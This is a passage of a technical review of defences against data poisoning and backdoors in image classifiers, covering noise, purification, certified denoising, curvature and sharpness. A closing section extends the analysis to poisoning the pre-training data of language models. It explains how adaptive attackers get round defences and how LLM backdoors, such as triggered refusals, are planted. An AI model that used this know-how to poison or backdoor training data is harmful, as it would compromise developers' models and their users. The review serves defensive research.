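| Uniform | 0% | 91.6% | 5% | 91.9% |

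Friendly noise alone left an attack success rate of 10% and an accuracy of 91.7%. Each 5% is one attack out of 20, so the success rates hardly differ. Friendly noise preserved about two points of accuracy with two of the noise types. But uniform random noise alone stopped every attack and left accuracy at 91.6%, which is as good as the full method, without any optimisation.

Random noise is much less useful when training updates only the last layer. Geiping and colleagues added random noise of plus or minus 16 in transfer learning, and Bullseye Polytope still succeeded 90% of the time. The full Friendly Noise method also did worse in this setting. It lowered the success rate of Bullseye Polytope from 100% to 35% and that of feature collision from 100% to 30%. Accuracy fell from 92% to 79% in both cases.

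Later tests of Friendly Noise by other researchers agree on gradient matching, with attack success rates between 0% and 8%, but not on Bullseye Polytope, with attack success rates of 8%, 10% and three out of five. Accuracy in those Bullseye Polytope tests stayed between 88% and 90%, so the large loss of accuracy in the original test may be due to the settings used.

In the original paper, Friendly Noise also lowered MetaPoison's success rate from 45% to 20%, but only the defended models were trained with random crops and flips. That difference accounts for their three-point gain in accuracy and may also account for some of the protection.

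### Noise guided by influence

*HINT* adds noise only to selected images. Van, Carey and Wu (2023), in *HINT*, assume that the defender has 1,000 trusted validation images, and they estimate how much each training image affects the model's average loss on them. By default, they alter the half of the training set with the largest effects. The noise for image i is a multiple of

g_vᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ₓgᵢ,

where g_v is the gradient of the average validation loss, H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and ∇ₓgᵢ describes how the image's own gradient changes with its pixels. By this estimate, each pixel moves in the direction that lowers the validation loss. The defender recalculates the noise three times during training.

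Gradient matching succeeded in all five trials without the defence and in none with it, while accuracy fell only from 93.7% to 93.0%. Feature collision and Bullseye Polytope each dropped from five successes to one. Training took about 50% longer with the defence. Accuracy is higher than with the other methods in this section, but five trials are too few to show much about security. No successes in five trials is compatible with a true success rate as high as 52%, and one success is compatible with a rate anywhere from about 1% to 72%.

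It is also unclear why validation loss should be a good guide, since a targeted attack barely changes it. Neither the choice of images nor the direction of the noise therefore has any particular connection to the target. The noise may work only because it disturbs poisons that happen to be in the selected half.

### Does randomness defeat an informed attacker?

Liu and colleagues argue that the random noise makes adaptive attacks on their defence impractical. An attacker who knows the procedure could allow for the friendly noise. But if the random noise raises or lowers every pixel by a fixed amount, an image with p pixels has 2ᵖ possible noise patterns. For a CIFAR-10 image, that number has more than 300 digits, and the defender draws a new pattern at every epoch.

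However, the attacker doesn't have to try every pattern. During 80 epochs, the victim trains on each poison with about 80 different patterns, and what moves the model is their combined effect. The attacker therefore needs poisons that work on average over the noise. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, a 2018 study of attacks on test images, describes the standard approach, called expectation over transformation. If z is the random noise and J the attacker's loss, then

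∇ E[J(x + z)] = E[∇J(x + z)],

so the attacker can estimate the gradient of the average by averaging the gradients for a sample of noise patterns. The error of that estimate depends on how much the gradients vary and how many patterns are in the sample. The total number of possible patterns doesn't matter, just as the accuracy of an opinion poll depends on how many people answer and how much they disagree, and hardly at all on the size of the country.

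*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) argues that an exponentially large number of random choices may not make an attack exponentially harder, because a moderate sample is often enough. In *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), averaging over ten draws removed all the benefit of random changes to the input. *Stochastic Security* (2020) needed more, about 150 draws, for a stable estimate of its own random defence. Both numbers are tiny compared with the number of possible patterns. These studies concern test images, but gradient matching already averages over random crops and flips in a similar way.

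The noise may still help, because averaging over it blurs fine patterns, and the best poison for the average may be much weaker than the best poison for a clean image. The size of the noise probably matters more than the number of noise patterns. Geiping and colleagues found that attackers could overcome ordinary adversarial training by simulating its perturbations while making the poisons, but only if those perturbations were smaller than the attacker's. Researchers have to measure how well the best poison for the average works.

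Liu and colleagues made one such measurement with Sleeper Agent, the gradient-matching backdoor attack. They added noise to the random transformations that the attack already simulates.

| What the attack allowed for | Success without defence | Success with defence |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 83.5% ± 7.6 | 21.5% ± 8.4 |
| Random noise | 80.3% ± 8.1 | 31.1% ± 9.5 |
| Random and friendly noise | 79.1% ± 8.3 | 30.5% ± 9.4 |

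With the defence in place, success rose from 21.5% for the original attack to about 31% for an adaptive one. They conclude that the adaptive attacks fail, because the success rates are within the reported error of one another. But with errors of this size, the 95% interval for the difference runs from a fall of about 15 points to a rise of about 34, so the test could hardly have detected a serious weakness.

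The true errors may also be smaller than reported. The reported errors match the formula for 24 yes-or-no outcomes, since √(0.215 × 0.785 / 24) is 8.4%, but each of the 24 trials produced a success rate over 1,000 images with the trigger. The formula gives the largest error that 24 rates with that average could have, so the increase may be more than chance.

The adaptive test also left out the most relevant attack, gradient matching with a single target, where the defence scored 0%. Liu and colleagues describe changes only to the simulated transformations. Against adversarial poisoning, the attacker did best by retraining their own network with the defence in place.

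*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) found that randomness can make a defence more vulnerable to repeated attacks and is often unnecessary for robustness, and recommends avoiding it where possible. Each time a company retrains its model on the same poisoned web images, a randomised defence makes new random choices, which gives the attacker another chance to succeed.

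### Passing the images through a generative model

Purification is another way to disturb a perturbation. A generative model redraws each training image in a way that should keep the visible content and lose the fine detail. The defender then trains on the redrawn images.

Branch, Pooladzandi and colleagues (2025), in *PUREVQ-GAN*, use a model with a small fixed vocabulary. An encoder turns a CIFAR-10 image into an 8-by-8 grid of vectors. The model replaces each vector z with the closest entry in a learned codebook of 512,

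the entry eₖ that minimises ‖z − eₖ‖,

and a decoder draws an image from the result. At nine bits per entry, the 64 entries hold at most 72 bytes, compared with 3,072 for the original pixels. A second network, trained to tell the reconstructions from real images, pushes the decoder to produce sharp ones. Without it, the defence still stopped the poisons, but the images were blurry and the classifier less accurate.

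Branch and colleagues' purifier, which processes each image in a single pass, cut the success rate of gradient matching from 44% to 0%, while accuracy fell from 94.8% to 92.8%. It cut the success rate of Bullseye Polytope from 46% to 0%, and accuracy rose slightly. Earlier purifiers gave about the same protection but refined each image over hundreds of steps, and Branch and colleagues report that theirs is over 50 times faster.

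Plain JPEG compression also reduced the success rate of both attacks to 0%. In the gradient-matching test, it gave 90.0% accuracy. The learned model gave nearly three points more, but no measurable gain in security. The undefended success rate of 44% is close to earlier results for ε at 8, so the poisons were probably the weaker kind that many defences can break.

Branch and colleagues also report that the purified images differ from the originals by a root-mean-square average of less than about 2.6 on the 0–255 scale, which is remarkably close for 72 bytes. The difference is also smaller than a typical poison's perturbation, so if the figure holds for the poisons too, much of each perturbation must survive purification.

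They state that attackers cannot bypass the codebook, but they report no adaptive attack. The codebook step has no useful derivative, which makes optimisation harder, but *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* describes a successful attack against input transformations that were both random and non-differentiable.

A purifier can also fail if its own training data is poisoned. Branch and colleagues trained theirs on the poisoned dataset itself, reasoning that the clean images, which made up 99% of it, would determine what the purifier learned. That worked against their three attacks. But *DataElixir* (2023), a defence that purifies images with a diffusion model, failed to remove a particular backdoor trigger when its model had been trained on data containing that trigger, although it still removed others.

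Some poisons survive a purifier that was not trained on them. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) tested a backdoor against one such purifier, DataElixir. The attack's success rate fell only from 98% to 78% on CIFAR-10 images, from 72% to 51% on ImageNet images, and from 98% to 82% on faces.

### Denoising with a certificate

Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024) combine purification with a mathematical guarantee in *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning*. They add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every training image, remove it in one step with a ready-made diffusion model, and train on the denoised images. A diffusion model learns to recover images from noise, so it can remove the poison's perturbation along with the noise that hides it.

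The guarantee comes from randomised smoothing, a technique first used for test images. The defender repeats the whole procedure many times with new noise, trains a separate model each time, and lets the models vote on the test image. If at least a share p of all such models would choose the winning label, and p is above one half, then the vote cannot change unless the attacker alters the training set by more than

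σ Φ⁻¹(p).

As before, Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into standard deviations. The defender estimates p from the votes, so the guarantee holds only with high probability.

The certificate applies to the vote of many models on one unmodified test image. It guarantees only that poisoning cannot change the label, which may already have been wrong. It doesn't cover backdoors, where the attacker also alters the test image. The limit applies to the total change across the whole training set, measured in the ℓ₂ norm (the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes). A 2025 revision of the paper, retitled *Certified Robustness to Clean-Label Poisoning Using Diffusion Denoising*, mentions this norm in the first sentence of its abstract.

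With pixel values from 0 to 1, changing every pixel of one CIFAR-10 image by 16 levels out of 255 gives a norm of

√(3,072 × (16/255)²) ≈ 3.48.

For 500 such images together, the norm is √500 × 3.48, or about 78. (The paper instead adds up the norms of the individual images, which would give 1,740.) If 10,000 models all vote the same way, p is at least 0.9993 at 99.9% confidence, and the certified limit is about 3.2σ. Even with σ at 1, the strongest noise in the main experiments, that limit is below the 3.48 needed to cover one fully altered image, let alone 500.

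Hong, Carlini and Kurakin acknowledge an "extremely large gap" between the protection measured in experiments and the protection they can guarantee, since existing attacks fail at perturbation sizes where the certificate guarantees nothing. They suggest that current attacks may be far from the worst possible, or that the certificate may be too cautious.

Most of the experiments used one trained model per dataset and 100 attacks per setting. Results for gradient matching from scratch depended heavily on how the attacker's changes were limited.

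| σ | Success, each pixel limited to 16 | Accuracy | Success, ℓ₂ norm limited | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 65% | 92.3% | 71% | 92.2% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 86.5% | 54% | 86.4% |
| 0.25 | 3% | 71.9% | 10% | 72.3% |
| 0.5 | 9% | 46.0% | 11% | 46.7% |

With light noise, the defence worked well against the usual kind of poison but poorly when the attacker could concentrate the change in fewer pixels. The success rate of Sleeper Agent with an ℓ₂ limit even rose from 41% to 67% at σ = 0.1. Stopping these attacks required stronger noise, which lowered accuracy by about 20 points. The remaining successes at σ = 0.5 may be ordinary errors, since a model that is wrong 54% of the time, with its errors spread evenly over nine wrong classes, would give any particular wrong label 6% of the time.

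Transfer learning was easier to defend. At σ of 0.1, the success rate of Bullseye Polytope with the pixel limit fell from 100% to zero, while accuracy fell only from 93.5% to 93.3%. On Tiny ImageNet, however, the attack's success rate stayed at 100% with the same setting.

To recover some accuracy, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin first trained the model on the original, possibly poisoned images for ten epochs and then switched to the denoised ones. The proof of the guarantee requires the suspect images to affect the model only through their noisy versions, so the guarantee can't hold with this training, although they state that it does. The gain in accuracy was also small, less than one point at σ = 0.25.

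Starting from a network already trained on ImageNet had a larger effect. It lowered the success rate of gradient matching from 65% to 14% without denoising, at 86.6% accuracy, and to 4% with denoising at σ = 0.1.

Deep k-NN, tested in this paper for comparison, removed 495 of the 50,000 images, including only 31 poisons, yet accuracy was 86.3% and the attack succeeded just 3% of the time. Removing 1% of the data cannot lower accuracy by six points. The models for that comparison were probably trained differently from the undefended ones, as seems to have happened in *SAGE*. If the denoised models were too, that difference may explain part of both the accuracy loss and the protection at σ of 0.1.

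### Costs and limits compared

The table collects the results for gradient matching on a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. The papers used different targets and training settings, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Method and source | Success before and after | Accuracy before and after | Extra work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial poisoning, s = 0.75 (Geiping and colleagues) | 90% → 0% | 92.0% → 88.3% | 16 times the training time |
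| Adversarial poisoning, s = 0.75 (Liu and colleagues) | 75% → 0% | 93.5% → 91.3% | 7 times the time of Friendly Noise |
| Friendly Noise (Liu and colleagues) | 75% → 0% | 93.5% → 91.5% | about 1.5 times the training time, as measured by Van and colleagues |
| Uniform random noise (Liu and colleagues) | 75% → 0% | 93.5% → 91.6% | almost none |
| *HINT* (Van and colleagues) | 5 of 5 → 0 of 5 | 93.7% → 93.0% | 1.5 times the training time, plus 1,000 trusted images |
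| JPEG compression (Branch and colleagues) | 44% → 0% | 94.8% → 90.0% | almost none |
| PureVQ-GAN (Branch and colleagues) | 44% → 0% | 94.8% → 92.8% | training a purifier with 300 million parameters |
| Diffusion denoising, σ = 0.1 (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin) | 65% → 9% | 92.3% → 86.5% | one pass through a ready-made diffusion model |

Nearly every defence works against an attacker who doesn't expect it, including those that take almost no effort. Near-zero success rates on these poisons therefore aren't enough to tell which defence is best. Accuracy, computing time and results against informed attackers are more useful measures. In tests by Liu and colleagues, for example, attacks succeeded 5% of the time against differentially private training, but accuracy fell to 75.7%. Only adversarial poisoning has been tested extensively against attackers who adapt to the defence, and it is also the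 slowest.

All of these methods rely in some way on the attacker's changes being small. In adversarial poisoning, the defender has to choose the limit, ε, to train against. Geiping and colleagues note that without a limit, an attacker could change the data arbitrarily. Liu and colleagues designed their noise for bounded perturbations and expect people or automatic filters to catch anything larger. If an attacker can use a larger ε without being noticed, the defender has to add more noise or denoise more heavily, and both reduce accuracy. The shape of the limit matters as well as its size. Diffusion denoising stopped most attacks under a limit on each pixel, but failed more than half the time under an ℓ₂ limit, which restricts only the total change.

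## Sharp regions and smooth training: what curvature reveals

A little noise stops poisons that outlier filters miss. Liu and colleagues argue that this is because a strong poison sits in a small region of pixel space where the loss is high and changes quickly, so noise easily moves the image out of it. Other researchers use curvature to detect backdoors or to strengthen attacks. They mean at least three different things by smoothness, and a result about one often doesn't apply to the others.

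### Three kinds of smoothness

The Hessian of a function is the matrix of its second derivatives, which measure how fast its gradient changes. It has one row and one column per variable. Each eigenvector of the Hessian is a direction, and the matching eigenvalue is the curvature in that direction. A large positive eigenvalue means the function curves sharply upwards in that direction, as it would across a narrow valley, and an eigenvalue near zero means it is flat or has a nearly constant slope.

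A network's loss depends on both the image x and the parameters θ, so it has two Hessians. The input Hessian, ∇ₓ²L, measures how the loss curves as the pixels change and the network stays fixed, and it has 3,072 rows for a CIFAR-10 image. The parameter Hessian, ∇_θ²L, measures how the loss curves as the parameters change and the data stay fixed. For a ResNet-18 it has about 11 million rows, so researchers compute only summaries such as the largest eigenvalue.

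In research on training, "sharpness" usually refers to the parameters. He and colleagues define it as

S(θ) = max L(θ + v) − L(θ), over all changes v with ‖v‖ ≤ ρ,

which is the most that the training loss can rise within a distance ρ of the current parameters.

The third kind of smoothness concerns the whole training run. Let z be the training data, A(z) the parameters that training produces from them, and φ some measurement of the finished model, such as its loss on a test image. Then f(z) = φ(A(z)) gives that measurement as a function of the data. Engstrom and colleagues call training metasmooth if the derivative of f changes slowly as the data change. Training can fail to be metasmooth even if the loss curves gently around the finished model, because a slight change in the data may lead to a different solution.

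### Why a strong poison might need a sharp region

The attacker wants the image's gradient to point in a new direction, but the perturbation bound allows only a slight change to each pixel. If the gradient varies slowly with the pixels, no permitted change will turn it far. Liu and colleagues conclude that the attacker needs base examples with sharp regions nearby, and that these become the effective poisons. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* makes the same argument in words, saying that an image with a smooth surrounding region becomes an ineffective poison.

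Neither paper writes out the bound, but it is short. Let g(x) be the gradient of an image's loss with respect to the parameters, and let M be the fastest rate at which g changes with the pixels anywhere within the perturbation bound. Then for any permitted change Δ,

‖g(x + Δ) − g(x)‖ ≤ M‖Δ‖.

If the right-hand side is smaller than ‖g(x)‖, the gradient can turn by at most an angle φ with

sin φ = M‖Δ‖ / ‖g(x)‖.

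If the base example's gradient starts at a right angle to the target's gradient, g_t, the attacker must change the base gradient by at least c times its original length to reach a cosine of c with g_t. A close match, with a cosine of 0.9, therefore requires a change of at least 90% of that length, while a cosine of 0.1 requires at least 10%.

The bound implies that a single closely matching poison needs a fast-changing gradient, but the attack as a whole may not need any such poison. In gradient matching, many weak matches can add up to a strong one. An attacker can therefore get a strong total match from base examples in fairly smooth regions, provided that the parts of their gradients that don't match the target gradient mostly cancel.

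M is the size of a mixed derivative, ∂²L/∂x∂θ, which measures how the parameter gradient changes with the pixels, so it also differs from both curvatures defined above. This derivative can be large even when the loss is flat in the pixels. For example, a linear model that predicts w · x, with loss ½(w · x − y)² and weights w at zero, predicts zero for every image. Changing the pixels therefore leaves the loss at ½y², and the input Hessian is zero. But the gradient for the weights is −yx, which turns by the same angle as x when the image changes.

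The bound also differs from real networks in other ways. M and ‖g(x)‖ both tend to shrink when a network becomes confident about an image, so the ratio M/‖g(x)‖ matters more than M. ResNet-18 sets negative activations to zero, so the gradient can jump when an activation crosses zero. Strictly speaking, no finite M exists for a region that contains such a jump. A large M also shows only that the gradient can turn, and it may never turn towards g_t.

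### The plotted loss surfaces

Liu and colleagues support the argument with plots. For one training image, they moved the pixels along two random directions and plotted 1 minus the cosine between the image's gradient and the target's gradient, g_t. The surface had deep valleys where the two gradients matched better. In a second plot, the ordinary training loss around an image rose locally at the point to which the attacker's perturbation had moved it. They also plotted a victim model's loss around all the poisons and found a sharp peak, which friendly noise and random noise each smoothed.

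*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* contains no such plots, so the visual evidence comes from one paper. It fits the argument but doesn't test it well. An image has 3,072 pixel values, and a plane through two random directions typically captures only about 2.6% of the length of any given perturbation. The plots may therefore miss most of what happens in the direction the attacker chose. Liu and colleagues write that some images lack these valleys, but the main plots include no clean images or ineffective poisons for comparison.

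The loss can also rise locally simply because the attacker made the correct label less probable. In the earlier example with three classes, lowering that probability from 0.90 to 0.80 raises the loss from 0.11 to 0.22, even if the loss surface is gentle. Such a rise is compatible with the finding in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* that effective poisons don't have the highest losses in the training set, because their loss may be high only compared with that of nearby versions of the same image.

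A more direct test would measure, before the attack, how fast each base example's gradient changes with its pixels, then check whether the examples with the fastest-changing gradients become the effective poisons. The success of noise as a defence can't replace this test, because noise may mask the poison's pattern whatever the shape of the loss.

### Input curvature as a sign of a trigger

For backdoors, there is a better reason to expect input curvature. A trigger is a small change to an image that must greatly change the model's answer. Granziol and Flynn (2025), in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, expand the loss around a clean image x for a trigger d:

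L(x + d) ≈ L(x) + d · ∇ₓL + ½ dᵀ(∇ₓ²L)d.

The loss here uses the image's true label. If the backdoor works, L(x + d) is large, so the gradient or the Hessian must be large in the trigger's direction. Where the gradient is close to zero, the Hessian must have an eigenvalue of about 2δL/‖d‖², where δL is the rise in the loss. Suppose a ten-class model gives triggered images the adversarial label with 99% probability and divides the remaining 1% evenly among the other nine labels. The loss rises by about ln 900, or 6.8. If the trigger changes four pixels by 1 each, the eigenvalue is about 3.4. This is only a rough guide, because the expansion is accurate for small changes, and changing a pixel from black to white is a large change.

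They argue that the parameter Hessian is poorly suited to detecting poisons. In linear regression it is XᵀX, where X holds the training inputs, so it contains no labels and false labels can't affect it. A faint trigger in a small share of the inputs hardly changes it either. The input Hessian is ββᵀ, where β is the vector of learned weights, and the trigger does change these weights. In logistic regression on handwritten digits, a backdoor raised the largest eigenvalue of the parameter Hessian only slightly, but raised that of the input Hessian much more.

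Their theory also predicts how the response grows. For random data with unit variance, where a share p of the examples carries a trigger of length s and a false label, the unregularised model's average response to the trigger is

s²p / (1 + s²p).

(The published formula has an extra factor of 2, which would let the response exceed the label the model learns to predict.) The response grows almost in proportion to the number of poisons at first, then levels off.

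Curvature may still appear too late to be useful. Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, studies kernel regression, a model that scores an image by its similarity to the training images and that also describes very wide neural networks. He assumes that the poisons are nearly identical, carry false labels and lie at a distance r from the triggered test image. If similarity falls off with distance as a bell curve of width ℓ, and the poisons change the model's score by Δf, they add a spike to the input Hessian of size

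(r²/ℓ⁴)(Δf)².

The spike depends on the square of Δf, so a weak backdoor raises it very little. The spike also vanishes as r approaches zero, although the attack still works. This happens because the poisons raise the score in a bell-shaped bump, and a triggered image close to them is at the top, where the slope is zero. Granziol concludes that spectral methods provably cannot detect such backdoors.

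That conclusion is too strong, because the spike comes from only one term of the Hessian, the squared slope of the score. The other term is the model's error times the curvature of the score. At the top of the bump, this curvature is −Δf/ℓ² in every direction. If the defender uses the image's true label, the error is large and the term doesn't vanish. It produces no spike because it is the same in all directions, but the surface is still curved. The score also changes by some amount Δ between the clean image and its triggered version, so its slope must be at least Δ/‖d‖ somewhere on the line between them. A small trigger therefore can't work on a surface that is flat everywhere, although a defender who measures only the two ends may detect nothing.

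Granziol tested the theory on a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. As the share of poison grew, the backdoor became effective before the Hessian's top eigenvector began to resemble the trigger. With more poison, the eigenvector, displayed as an image, looked like a noisy copy of the trigger. In some runs, the trigger matched the second or third eigenvector better than the first. A backdoor that slightly warps the whole image left a visible grid pattern even when only 0.1% of the data was poisoned.

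None of this applies directly to triggerless poisons. Gradient matching doesn't alter its target or need any nearby image to receive a different label, so the model's answer doesn't have to change quickly around the target. The attack may leave some curvature there, but the argument about small triggers gives no reason to expect it.

### Flattening the loss in the pixels

A defender can also try to reduce input curvature during training. Granziol adds a penalty to the loss,

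L + (κ/2)‖∇ₓL‖²,

so that the model learns to depend less strongly on any small set of pixels. The table shows his results with 2% of the data poisoned and random crops and flips in use.

| Penalty κ | Accuracy, 90 epochs | Attack success | Accuracy, 450 epochs | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 80.9% | 82.1% | 84.2% | 88.2% |
| 30,000 | 79.2% | 72.0% | 82.3% | 82.0% |
| 100,000 | 75.2% | 6.6% | 79.1% | 70.7% |

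The strongest penalty stopped the backdoor after 90 epochs but greatly reduced accuracy. Longer training recovered about four points of accuracy but raised attack success from 7% to 71%. Granziol says that combining the penalty with crops and flips produced the first networks known to be immune to data poisoning, but these figures don't support that claim.

He proves that the penalty reduces the model's capacity to fit its data, and that it shrinks the input gradient over time. The second proof leaves out ordinary training, which can make the input gradient grow again. The rate of shrinkage it guarantees also depends on the mixed derivative from the bound on poisons. The guarantee is strong where the parameter gradient changes quickly with the pixels, but a defender against gradient matching wants that gradient to change slowly. Penalising the input gradient might reduce the mixed derivative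 too, but the proof doesn't show this.

The closest evidence on gradient matching comes from ordinary adversarial training, which Granziol notes is roughly a penalty on the length of the input gradient. When Liu and colleagues tested adversarial training on 20 datasets, attack success fell only from 75% to 60%, a difference of three attacks, which could easily be chance. Accuracy fell from 93.5% to 92.0%.

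### Sharper minima in the parameters

Granziol and Flynn's case against the parameter Hessian is based on simple models, and deep networks can behave differently. In *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks*, Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2024) trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with and without backdoors and tracked the largest eigenvalue of the parameter Hessian. After about 100 epochs, when both accuracy and attack success had levelled off, the networks with each of the four backdoors were in clearly sharper minima than the clean network. Karim and colleagues attribute this to the backdoored networks having to learn two data distributions, one clean and one poisoned.

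They also prove an upper bound on the poisoned model's curvature. A higher upper bound doesn't prove that the curvature itself is higher, so the argument depends on the experiments.

Their defence retrains a backdoored model on a small set of clean images, usually 0.1% to 10% the size of the training set, and steers it towards a flatter minimum. The parameter Hessian is too large to compute in full, so they use the Fisher information matrix, which needs only first derivatives. To get this matrix, they take the outer product of the gradient of the log-probability with itself and average it over images and labels. A second term in the objective discourages large changes to the parameters that matter most for clean images. A faster version adjusts only the singular values of each weight matrix and takes about a fifth of the time. They tested the method on 14 backdoor attacks. Their threat model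 covers only attacks with triggers.

Sharpness may depend more on how a backdoor got into a model than on whether the model has one. In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) considered a defender who knows the trigger and compares the Hessian's largest eigenvalue on clean and triggered images. The test detected backdoors that came from poisoned data but missed those that an attacker had written directly into the weights. For the handcrafted backdoors, the eigenvalue was 1.5 to 100 times smaller on triggered images than on clean ones. An attacker who can only alter training images can't write a backdoor into the weights directly, but the result shows that a model at a flat minimum can still have one.

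For triggerless poisons, the best evidence comes from He and colleagues, who trained victims with sharpness-aware minimisation, which tends to find flatter minima. At each step, this method moves the parameters to a nearby point with a higher training loss, then uses the gradient from that point to update the original parameters. Gradient matching succeeded 74.3% of the time against these victims and 73.1% against ordinary ones, so training for flatter minima gave no protection. The success rate of Sleeper Agent, a backdoor made with the same objective, fell from 91.8% to 79.9%. This fits the idea that sharp minima in the parameters matter more for triggers than for single targets, although He and colleagues didn't measure the sharpness of the finished models.

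Mix-up, which changes the images by blending pairs of training images and their labels, did more. It lowered the success rate of gradient matching to 58.4%.

### Poisons that survive retraining

Attackers can use parameter smoothness too. The Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack, or SAPA, prepares for a nearby network on which the attack works poorly. Let Q(θ) be the loss on the target with the adversarial label. The attacker chooses the poisons so as to minimise

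max Q(θ* + v), over all v with ‖v‖ ≤ ρ,

where θ* are the parameters that result from training on the poisoned data. The maximum is hard to find exactly, so He and colleagues take one step of length ρ in the direction that raises Q fastest, which is v = ρ g_t/‖g_t‖. (The published formula multiplies by the gradient's length where it should divide.) They then run gradient matching with the gradient at θ* + v as the one to imitate. In practice, θ* comes from a network trained on clean data, as in the original attack.

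The effect of this step depends on the parameter Hessian of the attacker's loss. If H is that Hessian, the new gradient is approximately

g_t + ρHg_t/‖g_t‖.

When the attacker's loss has little curvature along g_t, the new gradient is almost the same as the old one and SAPA reduces to gradient matching. When the curvature is high, the poisons match a gradient that is more relevant to networks some distance away in weight space. With a 1% budget, the attacks had the following success rates against a ResNet-18 trained from scratch.

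| Data and ε | Gradient matching | With SAPA |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ε = 16 | 72.9% | 80.1% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8 | 35.4% | 48.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 4 | 10.3% | 16.7% |
| CIFAR-100, ε = 16 | 90.2% | 91.6% |
| CIFAR-100, ε = 8 | 62.1% | 86.8% |
| CIFAR-100, ε = 4 | 11.3% | 31.6% |

The reported errors are between 1.5 and 4 points, so the gain on CIFAR-10 with ε at 16 could be chance, but the gains at 8 are too large to be chance. SAPA also did better in all six settings at a budget of 0.2%. On CIFAR-10 with ε at 16, it raised success against VGG11 from 42.9% to 47.6% and against a pre-trained vision transformer, a quite different network, from 36.2% to 41.5%. These gains are similar to the one on ResNet-18, so most of the loss from guessing the wrong type of network remains.

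A poison can therefore fail after small changes to its pixels, yet keep its effect through large changes to the model's parameters. This is why noise can stop an attack that ordinary retraining doesn't.

### Attacks that differentiate through training

Metasmoothness matters most to an attacker who computes how the finished model would change as each poisoned pixel changes. Engstrom and colleagues call this derivative of f the metagradient. For T training steps and a splitting factor k, their algorithm stores about k log_k T intermediate states and runs training about 1 + log_k T times. With 1,000 steps and k = 10, this is about 30 stored states and four runs.

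Engstrom and colleagues computed exact metagradients through standard training, but the values were often infinite and rarely helped the optimisation. To find smoother training procedures, they trained a ResNet-9 network on CIFAR-10 three times, adding random noise to 1,000 images before the second run and adding the same noise again before the third. They checked whether each parameter moved in the same direction both times. Their score is a weighted average of these agreements, with more weight on the parameters that moved most, and ranges from −1 if every parameter reversed direction to 1 if none did.

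Standard training scored poorly for smoothness. Wider networks, normalisation before each activation function instead of after it, and a smaller final output all improved the score. The smoothest versions were nearly as accurate as the best ones, and metagradients worked much better on them.

For their poisoning attack, they made the training procedure smooth and then repeatedly adjusted 1,000 of the 40,000 training images (2.5%) in the direction that raised validation loss. Each adjustment used a new training run with different starting parameters and image order, so the poisons didn't depend on one set of random choices. This untargeted attack caused the 14-point drop in test accuracy described earlier. The pixels could take any valid value and the labels could change, so the poisons were much less constrained than clean-label ones.

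### Whether rougher training would protect a defender

A defender can't reliably stop the attack by training less smoothly. When Engstrom and colleagues added the same poisons to the data of a standard, non-smooth training procedure, accuracy still fell from 92.8% to 82.6%. The attacker needs a smooth procedure only to make the poisons, and can use a smooth stand-in for the victim's procedure however the victim trains.

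The four points that the defender saved may not be due to roughness at all. The standard procedure differed from the attacker's in several ways, and most unexpected changes to training weaken a poison. To separate the two effects, someone would have to test the same poisons on a different but equally smooth procedure.

Rough training is even less promising as a defence against gradient matching, because that attack never differentiates through a training run. It needs derivatives of the loss at fixed parameters, which exist whether or not small changes in the data have predictable effects on the finished model. The attack has high success rates against models trained with ordinary procedures, the kind that Engstrom and colleagues found not to be metasmooth.

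The roughness would also hurt the defender. Sharper minima in the parameters tend to go with worse accuracy on new data, and a model whose loss changes quickly with the pixels is easier to fool with altered test images. If training responds erratically to its data, the defender, like the attacker, will find it hard to predict the effect of any one image. Defenders can also use metagradients to estimate an image's influence on a prediction, which helps when tracing an error back to its poisons.

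## Whether the findings hold for language models

Almost all the evidence so far comes from image classifiers. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 50,000. At every position the model gives each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, and training raises the probability of the token that actually does. Developers first pre-train the model on a huge body of text, then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of prompts with example answers. Poisons can enter the training data at either stage.

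The attacker still uses gradients, but text has no equivalent of a small perturbation bound. A pixel can change by 8 levels out of 255 without anyone noticing, whereas changing a token means replacing it with a different one. The clean-label condition doesn't carry over neatly either. In pre-training, each token is the label for the text before it, so an edit changes both inputs and labels.

The size of pre-training sets also helps the attacker. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) points out that developers often check fine-tuning data by hand, while pre-training sets are too large to verify fully. It considers an attacker who controls 0.1% of the pre-training data, which would be a billion tokens out of a trillion. The attacker usually wants to change how the model behaves, for example by making it refuse every request that contains a certain phrase, rather than to get one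 input mislabelled.

### Gradient matching with tokens

*Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) applies gradient matching to pre-training for a benign purpose: helping a data owner prove that someone trained a model on her dataset. The owner picks a secret prompt of random tokens and a random response, then makes the poisons by gradient matching, with this pair in place of the mislabelled target. Because tokens are discrete, she optimises a probability distribution over the vocabulary at each position and then samples real tokens from the result.

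The method worked on models with 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters, trained from new random starts, with less than 0.005% of the tokens poisoned. Bouaziz and colleagues measure success by how improbable the model's predictions would be if it had never seen the data. A random token lands among an unpoisoned model's 20 likeliest with probability 20/49,136. For four secrets with one-token responses, the chance that all four land there is

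(20/49,136)⁴ ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹⁴,

which is about the best result for the 360-million-parameter model. A tiny probability like this is strong proof that the model learned something from the poisons, but the model need not have ranked the secret response first. The test also suited the attack. No ordinary text contains the random prompt, so nothing in the clean data pushes the model towards another answer, whereas image poisons have to outweigh the clean images of the target's class.

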